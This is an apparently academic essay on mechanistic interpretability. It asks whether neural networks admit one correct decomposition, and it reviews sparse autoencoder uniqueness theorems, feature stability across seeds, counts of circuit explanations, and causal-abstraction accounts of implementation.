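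The same reasoning applies to the two-number layer. Inputs in which one number is zero lie on two lines, which determine the axes. If both numbers vary freely, the inputs fill the plane and the choice of axes remains open. Hillar and Sommer exclude this case by requiring k to be smaller than m.

The proof requires far more data than a real autoencoder could be trained on. One version of the theorem needs k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k active entries. That is nine samples in the three-dimensional example, but about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 entries with 40 active. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer mention experiments in which much less data seemed to be enough. They left noisy data to future work, though experiments suggested that similar results would hold.

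The theorem only allows comparisons between dictionaries with the same m and k, which is a more serious limit for the monist. The monist can't use it to choose between the six latents for colours and shapes and the nine for their combinations, because the two dictionaries differ in both m and k.

### When two sparse autoencoders should agree

Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct a language model's activations exactly, so a uniqueness theorem for them must allow for error. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) give such a theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would return nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. They want identifiability because, they write, mechanistic interpretability assumes that a model has a "true mechanism", so two autoencoders that find different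 candidates for it "surely cannot both be correct".

They begin with a negative result, which is that two autoencoders can have the same dictionary and still disagree about every input. Their construction includes four directions in a plane, for example

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5

The point (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂, but it also equals about 0.745d₃ + 0.745d₄. One encoder could always use the first pair and another the second. Both decompositions would be exact and use two entries, but they would share no active features. Comparing dictionaries, as many studies do, would not reveal this difference.

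To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues use a stronger form of the independence condition:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary, z is a sparse code and ‖·‖ means length. The condition requires a combination of entries to be about as long as its code. If δ = 0, entries that are active together are perpendicular. If δ is below 1, no combination can cancel to zero the way d₁ + d₂ − 0.745d₃ − 0.745d₄ does in the example. Checking every possible set of entries is infeasible, so the researchers require the condition only for sets formed by pooling the active entries of two observed inputs.

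They also assume that the strengths vary enough and that no two entries always occur together. This excludes the pair of inseparable features described in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Under these conditions, they prove that two autoencoders with a reconstruction error of at most ε have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, and that the remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does. When the researchers later rewrote the proof so that a computer could check it, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it.

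They then changed the standard autoencoder in three steps. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for violating the length condition, and gave the encoder several rounds of calculation instead of one. In each case they compared runs that differed only in their random seeds. The table shows the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary entries and the overlap between active entries (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either).

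| Autoencoder | Synthetic data: dictionary | Synthetic data: overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With length penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With longer encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The researchers generated synthetic data consisting of 768-dimensional points built from 4,096 random directions. On these data, the final design recovered almost the same decomposition every time. But on Pythia-160M, a small language model, its decompositions varied more between runs than the standard design's did. An overlap of 0.375 corresponds to about 22 shared entries out of 40.

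This happened even though the final design rebuilt Pythia's activations more accurately than the others. Its error was still 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the simpler synthetic data, so the theorem guarantees little about the real model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training often fails to find the best solution, but they also say their autoencoders may have been too small. They don't claim that an autoencoder that met their condition would have found the true features.

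### Recovering a ReLU network from its outputs

Uniqueness theorems for weights concern how much the weights can differ between two networks of the same shape that give the same output for every input. Some differences are always possible. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. In a ReLU network, so does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights, because ReLU(2u) = 2ReLU(u).

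In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Kording discuss when these are the only differences. They cite a proof by Phuong and Lampert that every architecture has some ReLU networks with no other symmetries. Rolnick and Kording show that, for such networks, one can often work out the weights from inputs and outputs alone.

This is possible because each neuron leaves a bend in the function. Consider

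f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 3)

The function's slope is 0 below x = 1, 1 between x = 1 and x = 3, and 3 above x = 3. The function bends where each neuron switches on, and each change in slope equals the product of that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. When a network has several inputs, a first-layer neuron bends the function along a flat surface, and the tilt of that surface determines the ratios between the neuron's incoming weights.

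Any invertible matrix M can be inserted between two purely linear layers without changing the output, since W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁). *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (Bagherian, Gornet et al., 2021) therefore observes that nonlinear functions can make a network easier to identify.

A bend doesn't show on which side the neuron is active, however. ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) bend at the same place and differ only by u. In some networks these differences cancel:

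ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x)

Both sides are 0 for negative x, rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stay at 1 for larger x. At x = 5, both neurons on the left are active and both on the right are inactive. Knowing the network's output for every input would still leave two possible mechanisms, although switching off neurons would distinguish them.

Theorems exclude such cases in different ways. Bagherian and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer and a direct connection from input to output. They prove that the weights are unique, up to reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons, if no neuron is disconnected, no two neurons read from parallel directions, and all first-layer weights are non-negative. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two deeper networks that agree on a limited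 set of inputs must have the same weights, up to the same changes. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) addresses the ambiguity about which side of its boundary a neuron is active on by proving that, for suitably generic weights, flipping neurons in the last hidden layer always leaves a linear term behind.

Not every network meets these conditions. Rolnick and Kording found that networks with extra symmetries fill a region of positive volume in the space of weights. For example, a neuron in the second layer might compute ReLU(−h − 1), where h is the output of an earlier ReLU and so is never negative. This neuron is always off, and small changes to its weights don't change the network's output.

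These results matter to monism even though interpretability researchers already have the weights and don't need to recover them. The theorems show that a ReLU layer's neurons are not an arbitrary choice of axes, since one can reorder and rescale the neurons without changing the network's function, but generally not rotate them. This supports monists who accept a neuron-by-neuron account as the one correct decomposition. It doesn't single out one decomposition into mechanisms spread across many neurons, because the same weights can be written as a sum in many ways. The theorems also concern feedforward ReLU networks, whereas language models contain attention layers too.

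### How many features recur between seeds

The most direct way to check whether a language model's activations determine a unique dictionary is to train an autoencoder twice on the same model and data, changing only the seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. With 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They also found that features differed between seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of autoencoder.

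A percentage like this depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in pairing features one to one between runs. Its strictest measure counts a pair as shared only if matching features by the directions they read from and matching them by the directions they write to both produce that pair, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Two directions 45 degrees apart can pass this test. They are much closer than random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a large space, but far from the near-identity that the uniqueness theorems describe.

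The choice of method also affects stability. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with a ReLU and a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, even at the same sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion words or word fragments, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents and 56% with 128, but almost none with 256. In the two sparser settings, stability rose with more training data. The lower stability with more active latents is consistent with the theorems, whose conditions become harder to meet as k grows.

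In the same study, data from one autoencoder was often enough to predict which features would recur in another. A ranking based on six statistics from a single training run placed a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a ranking based only on how often each feature was active. Instability is therefore spread unevenly across the dictionary.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text, but they are not simply noise. In synthetic data where a true feature occupied several dimensions, different runs recovered the same subspace but divided it into different latents.

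This helps a monist who is willing to treat the subspace as the part. Treating it that way is the same remedy as grouping parameter components before comparing runs, but it gives up the original hope that each latent would correspond to one feature. Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical and conclude that the features are a useful way to divide activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

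### Combining dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the size of a dictionary produces differences that comparing seeds can't show. Leask and colleagues studied these differences by "stitching" latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it contributes information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there, so they swap it with its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of adding it.

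They couldn't test every combination, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2 Small, they treated a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When they went from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger dictionary fell below this threshold. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.589 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.293 higher. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete and didn't just describe the same information more coarsely.

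Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents from the smaller dictionaries. To test whether they were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a large GPT-2 autoencoder. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The meta-latents explained 55.47% of the variation among the directions and resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

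These results show that many latents have simpler components, but not that the components are the network's atoms. Nearly half of the variation remained unexplained, and a different number of meta-latents might have given different components. The results don't contradict Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which doesn't apply when the size of the dictionary changes, but they mean that a monist who relies on the theorem has to say which size is correct.

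### Comparison with random directions

A unique dictionary would be of little use if researchers couldn't recognise it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual quality measures make this possible. They first generated 100-dimensional data from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

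When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other recent designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the data. One of these three recovered only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

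The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions that had random parts. One version kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the directions its encoder reads from. A "soft-frozen" version could adjust its dictionary directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

The soft-frozen autoencoder did nearly as well as the fully trained one. In one comparison it explained 79% of the variation in activations, against 85% for the trained one. To measure interpretability, the researchers had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen version and 90% for the trained one. Another test measured whether one fact about a subject could be edited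 while preserving others, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak. The trained autoencoder scored about 0.72–0.74, and the soft-frozen one reached 0.78 in one setting.

However, soft-frozen directions still have a lot of room to learn, so they are less random than the name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. Fully random dictionaries did clearly worse on two of the tests, explaining 58% of the variation and scoring 0.57–0.62 on editing. They matched fully trained dictionaries on another test, which used a single latent to detect a concept such as sentiment. In one setting, both were right 70% of the time. This may be because some of the 73,728 latents will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how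 researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a case against autoencoders in general.

### Whether the tools or the assumptions fail

A monist can attribute most of this instability to the tools. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data had true features, and one design found nearly all of them while others missed nearly all. Researchers using these different designs would have disagreed about the features even though a correct answer existed. Likewise, if different seeds give different features on a language model, that doesn't show that the model's activations lack a unique structure.

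A critic can reply that the researchers put the features into the synthetic data. Hillar and Sommer likewise assume that a sparse code generated the data. The critic doubts that a language model's activations have such a structure, so a theorem that assumes it can't settle the dispute.

This objection is strong, but it doesn't affect every theorem equally. Nelson and colleagues make no assumption about how the activations arose. Their result applies to any two autoencoders that are accurate enough and meet the other conditions, so the assumption that true features exist is partly testable. If researchers found autoencoders that met these conditions with almost no error, the theorem would imply that they agree, without assuming true features in advance. The autoencoders in these studies are not close to that standard.

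Even this kind of agreement might not reveal the network's own parts. Nelson and colleagues describe autoencoders as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and their theorem gives conditions under which the patches are identifiable. But if a model's activations lie along a smooth curve, every run could divide it at the same places, perhaps because some stretches are more common in the data, even though the curve itself has no divisions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a circle in the activations might be a single feature or might be produced by several correlated one-dimensional features. Researchers have to choose between these two descriptions before they can apply a recovery theorem.

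Zhang and Wang (2026) raise a similar problem about the level of detail in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They argue that researchers invoke criteria such as uniqueness and atomicity without first saying what the features are for. A dictionary with too few features omits or merges concepts, and one with too many contains duplicates or entries that are never active. Calling a dictionary too small or too large assumes that there is a correct number of concepts. The uniqueness theorems don't supply that number, so the monist would have to derive it from the network, along with the number of active entries and the assumption that each feature is a single direction.

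## Counting the explanations that fit one small network exactly

Uniqueness theorems depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check in a large model. Researchers can instead list every candidate explanation of a small enough network and count how many meet the usual criteria. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks that had only a handful of neurons and had learned simple logic tasks. Nearly all of these networks had many explanations that met the criteria perfectly, and most of the explanations were incompatible with each other.

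### Two ways to search for an explanation

The main task is XOR. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation here is an algorithm built from logic gates, plus a statement of where each gate is in the network.

One strategy, "where-then-what", begins with the location. The researchers take a circuit, which here can be any subnetwork with a path from input to output. They run it by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and compare its answers with the network's:

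circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same answer ÷ all inputs)

XOR has four possible inputs, so a circuit that matches the network on three of them has an error of 0.25. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.

The researchers then interpret the circuit by giving each neuron a logic gate and a rule that translates its activations into 0 or 1. These rules form a consistent mapping if running the network for a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the gate. Suppose two neurons translate to 1 and 0, and they feed into a neuron labeled AND. The gate gives 0, so the mapping is consistent only if that neuron's activation also translates to 0.

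The other strategy, "what-then-where", begins with an algorithm, such as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The test is an interchange intervention, which copies a value from a run on one input into a run on another. For the input (1, 0), the value of A AND B is 0 and the answer is 1. Replacing that 0 with the value from (1, 1), which is 1, changes the algorithm's answer to 0. If a neuron holds A AND B, copying its activation from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) should also change the network's answer to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the copying. XOR has 16 input pairs for each intermediate value.

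### What the XOR counts contain

For one XOR network, the first strategy found 85 perfect circuits. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. For the second strategy, the researchers tried only two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places, counting only "minimal" mappings (those that no other mapping contains). The criteria therefore determined neither the algorithm nor its location.

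Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network in more detail, and it shows how such large numbers arise. It had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total. One of the sparser circuits had 24 interpretations, half of which disagree with the other half about the first hidden layer. The listed thresholds imply that one neuron in that layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. A high threshold makes it a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0), and a low threshold makes it a NAND gate (0 only if both are 1). A monist can reply that the neuron roughly counts the inputs that are 1, so it is neither gate, and that the conflict arises because the method allows only two values.

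Other interpretations differ only in situations that never occur. For example, two of the 24 assign the same gates everywhere except at the output. If P and Q are the values of the two neurons that feed the output, then the output is NOT P in one interpretation and (NOT P) AND Q in the other. These formulas give different results only when P and Q are both false, which never happens in this network.

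| Inputs | P | Q | NOT P | (NOT P) AND Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No input produces the last row, so both interpretations pass. An experimenter could produce that row by overwriting the two neurons, and the network's output would then count against at least one interpretation. Hu and colleagues recommend interventions like this, designed to distinguish between rival accounts of what a part does.

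The second strategy left far fewer candidates for this network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted perfectly, with 12 mappings onto the network in total. That count overstates how much the mappings differ, because the four formulas form two pairs that differ only in the labels 0 and 1. For example, one formula places A AND B in the same neuron where its partner places NOT (A AND B). Merging these pairs leaves six mappings, which all put AND in the same neuron. They differ in which of two other neurons supplies the value of A OR B, and in whether the second hidden layer has a role in the algorithm.

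Much of the reported total comes from the way explanations are counted or from untested cases, but more than one explanation remains without these. Two different neurons can still play the same role in the same algorithm and each pass a causal test with a perfect score.

### Wider networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count with different random seeds and layer widths. Leaving out networks with no valid explanation, they found these medians:

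| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit interpretations | Minimal mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The figures for circuits are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Incomplete training does little to account for how many explanations fit. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places in the network where each one fitted. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations. These networks had learned nothing, so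 an explanation can meet the criteria without describing a learned mechanism.

A monist might object that a network with one easy task has spare neurons, while a language model has to use its neurons for many things at once. The experiments give this some support. When the researchers trained three-neuron-wide networks to compute several gates in parallel, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of tasks rose from one to four, but didn't change significantly between four and six. Nobody knows whether many more tasks would reduce the number to one.

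The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST images. They could search only its last few layers, which had at most three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the whole network when joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they searched was as small as the toy networks, and the task was still a single easy one. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

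### Whether stricter criteria leave one explanation

The usual criteria ignore much of what the network does. Researchers measure circuit error by running a circuit alone, so they do not test what the removed neurons contribute in the full network. Méloux and colleagues agree that the current criteria are too weak to guarantee uniqueness. They suggest a fuller version of causal abstraction that requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

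Removing parts of a network can also give misleading results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the activations barely varied between questions. The model needed a steady signal from these neurons, but the tests gave no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

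Stricter criteria remove some rival explanations. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran an automated circuit search several times on GPT-2 for indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to continue a sentence with the right one of two names. When a circuit only had to get the name right, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined connections. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%. The monist can expect stricter criteria to bring explanations closer together, although 34% is still far from agreement.

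Researchers also have to choose how to make a criterion stricter. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four grades of minimality for circuits and illustrate them with a network of six parts. The network combines the parts by XOR (written ⊕):

output = v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆

Here v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. Each circuit in the table gives the right output for every input.

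| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

Five circuits are subset-minimal: v₁ alone, and each of the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Only the strongest grade leaves a single circuit, v₁. But v₁ fails the rule from parameter decomposition that one can remove the unused parts in any combination. Removing v₂ and leaving v₃ in place changes the output, so the network uses v₂. The smallest circuit that passes this rule contains v₁ to v₅, the same circuit given as the example for the weakest grade. Both criteria are strict and leave exactly one smallest circuit, but the two circuits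 differ. A monist would have to argue that one criterion is the right test of what the network does.

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should reject a very different explanation because it has one more node. This objection is weaker against a description-length measure, which would also count the bits needed for the gates and thresholds, but the result would then depend on the choice of code. A perfect causal score doesn't single out one explanation either, because, by a theorem, any algorithm can align with any network if the alignment maps are flexible enough.

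### One mechanism with spare paths

The monist's other main reply is that the perfect circuits are compatible. If two neurons both compute A OR B, the network has one mechanism with a redundant path. Each circuit describes only part of that mechanism, so it would be a mistake to present either one as the whole explanation.

Yavuz's second experiment shows that one mechanism can easily produce many circuits. Three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the main character (Simba). This shifted the model's preference to the intermediate answer, Simba in this example, in 28 of 32 cases. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two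 subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the shift.

But the neurons' effects came close to adding up. If each of 12 neurons pushes the answer by one unit and changing the answer takes four units, any four neurons are enough. There are then 495 smallest circuits, and many pairs of them share no neurons. Yet one rule, that the pushes add up, describes the mechanism. If the change takes seven units, any two of the smallest circuits must overlap, because there are only 12 neurons. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident of its original answer, but in only 4 of 13 where it was more confident. He chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

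*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best support for the redundancy reply in larger models. The researchers studied a copying task, in which a model sees A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the words were. In the largest model, two circuits shared only about 38% of their combined connections when their words were equally common, and about 37% when their words differed in frequency.

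These circuits differed in structure but apparently computed the same thing. In all but the smallest model, the connections that recurred across most of the frequency groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Connections found for only one group recovered none of it by themselves. When added to the recurring connections, they helped with other words nearly as much as with the words they came from. The same tests did detect a difference in small models known to use different components for two different rules. The researchers conclude that the search picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones. This fits monism about the computation but counts against treating any single circuit as the mechanism.

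Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the name task in isolation, with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, and both chose the right name every time. According to Chen and colleagues, such circuits are all active in normal operation, so they are not spare paths like the backup components known from earlier work, which take over only when the main ones fail.

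However, their own figures make it hard to see the two circuits as independent mechanisms. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the second circuit depends on the few connections it shares with the first, or it works only when most of the model is switched off. The search partly selected for this drop, since it also rewarded circuits whose removal harmed performance.

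Chen and colleagues also explain mathematically why such circuits should exist. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that many different sets of connections must add up to almost the same output. A monist can reply that if sheer numbers guarantee that some small set of connections gives the right answers, then finding one is weak evidence that the model works that way.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives a more direct reason to doubt that circuits are interchangeable. Mahale searched for circuits in one model on one task, using thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them returned a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Circuits that carry out the same computation should succeed and fail on the same sentences, but agreement between these circuits was barely above chance (a Cohen's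 kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). The most common result attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common attributed it to the late layers.

However, about a third of these circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest chose the right name about half the time, no better than guessing. They are poor explanations, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted only perfect ones. The larger circuits were up to 95% accurate and still made different mistakes, which is harder to explain by redundancy. The study covers one model and one task.

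A monist who treats all the working paths as one mechanism also has to say where that mechanism ends. In 20 searches, Chen and colleagues found circuits that averaged about 930 connections and had only 11 in common. Together the circuits used 7,382 connections, nearly a quarter of those in the model, and the total kept growing as more circuits were added. The 11 shared connections got over 90% of the names right by themselves, so they might be the core of a single mechanism. But the researchers could avoid even the three most important of them by searching separately for circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns.

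## Whether causal structure alone can fix an algorithm

Several explanations of the same small logic network can all score perfectly on causal tests. Philosophers of computation faced a more general form of this problem decades ago when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a particular program. They found that almost any object runs almost any program if people may freely choose how to match the object's states to the program's. If the same holds for neural networks, a network's causal process can't make one account of its algorithm right and the others wrong.

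### How a rock could run a program

According to an early theory, an object runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that its physical changes match the program's steps. Suppose a program alternates between two states, P and Q, and a rock warms in the sun from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and then 13. If we map 10 and 12 to P, and 11 and 13 to Q, the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, so it counts as running the program. Other mappings would make it run any other program for four steps. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used "triviality arguments" of this kind against theories that put so few limits on the mapping.

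The rock's mapping covers only what happened, not what the rock would have done if it had started in Q. It also treats the rock's whole state as one unit, while most programs keep track of several things at once. David Chalmers (1996) therefore proposed a stricter test. Each component of the program's state needs its own physical part, and the causal relations between the parts have to match the program's rules, including rules for situations that never arise. A rock fails this test because it has no parts that would respond correctly to every setting of a program's variables.

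Chalmers's test resembles the experiment that separated selection sort from insertion sort, and it seems to give the monist what the causal argument needs.

### One gate, two functions

Chalmers's conditions don't determine what the states of a part stand for. For example, an electronic gate might output a high voltage when both input voltages are high and a low voltage otherwise. This gate computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, but OR if low voltage stands for 1.

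| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading with high = 1 (AND) | Reading with low = 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

No experiment on the gate can favour one reading over the other, because both always predict the same voltages. If the engineers may also use one labelling for the inputs and the opposite one for the outputs, the gate can be read as NAND or NOR.

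A monist can treat this as harmless relabelling, as Méloux and colleagues do when they decline to count swapped 0s and 1s as a new explanation. This is a fair reply if the aim is to describe the physical process. But it means that the gate has one pattern of voltages, and there is no further fact about whether it computes AND or OR. Someone who wants to explain a network as checking whether two conditions both hold needs to know what its states represent.

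Oron Shagrir (2001) and other philosophers have suggested that an independent account of representation could narrow down what a system computes. If a high input voltage means that a door is closed, for instance, the gate's output indicates whether both doors are closed. This works best for inputs and outputs, whose meaning people can often infer from the system's surroundings. Many philosophers hold that the meaning of the states in between comes at least partly from their causal role. But we identify a state's causal role by saying which algorithm it belongs to, so we can't then use its meaning to determine the algorithm.

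### Implementation as causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate Chalmers's idea in the language of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A hard intervention replaces one of these rules with a constant. Let L be the causal model of a network and H that of an algorithm. To compare them, we need a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

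τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Run gives the values of all the variables. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

In the simplest case, researchers sort some of the network's neurons into groups that don't overlap, and each group supplies one variable of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand to illustrate this. Its task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike in one respect: either both pairs match, or neither does. The first two neurons compare the first pair:

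h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, both neurons are zero; otherwise exactly one is positive. The group therefore supplies a variable that is 1 ("same") when h₁ = h₂ and 0 ("different") when they differ. Overwriting the neurons with 1 and 0 sets this variable to "different", and the rest of the network responds as it would to two different objects.

In trained networks, groups of neurons rarely match an algorithm's variables this neatly. In earlier experiments on a network trained for the same task, researchers could not find matching groups until they rotated the activations in a hidden layer, which replaces the neurons with new axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow an invertible re-description of the network, called the alignment map, before the grouping. A network implements an algorithm if, under some permitted alignment map, it can be grouped to match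 the algorithm in this way.

Setting a re-described variable can involve more than overwriting a neuron. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) work out when such operations behave like ordinary interventions. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. For example, suppose a network stores the number 472. Changing the tens digit to 0 and the units digit to 5 gives 405 in either order, so the digits can count as separate variables even though the network stores one number. "Flip this value" fails the second condition, because flipping a value twice restores the original.

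These conditions make the interventions orderly, but they don't settle which re-descriptions to permit. The definition leaves that class open.

### Two circuits for one task

Geiger and colleagues show how much depends on this choice with two small circuits. Both receive four inputs that are 0 or 1. Circuit M compares each pair and then compares the results:

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ and A₄ are the same
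- C = 1 if B₁ and B₂ are the same

Circuit M* also has two intermediate variables. D₁ is the same as B₁, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D₂. Checking whether D₁ and D₂ have the same value recovers B₂. This re-description is invertible, since D₁ and B₂ together determine D₂.

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't:

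| | First intermediate value | Second intermediate value | Output | B₂ recovered from M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | B₁ = 1 | B₂ = 0 | 0 | – |
| M* | D₁ = 1 | D₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an experimenter sets B₂ to 1 in M. This makes B₁ and B₂ equal, so the output changes to 1. The equivalent intervention in M* is to make D₂ copy D₁, which gives D₂ = 1 and an output of 1, as in M.

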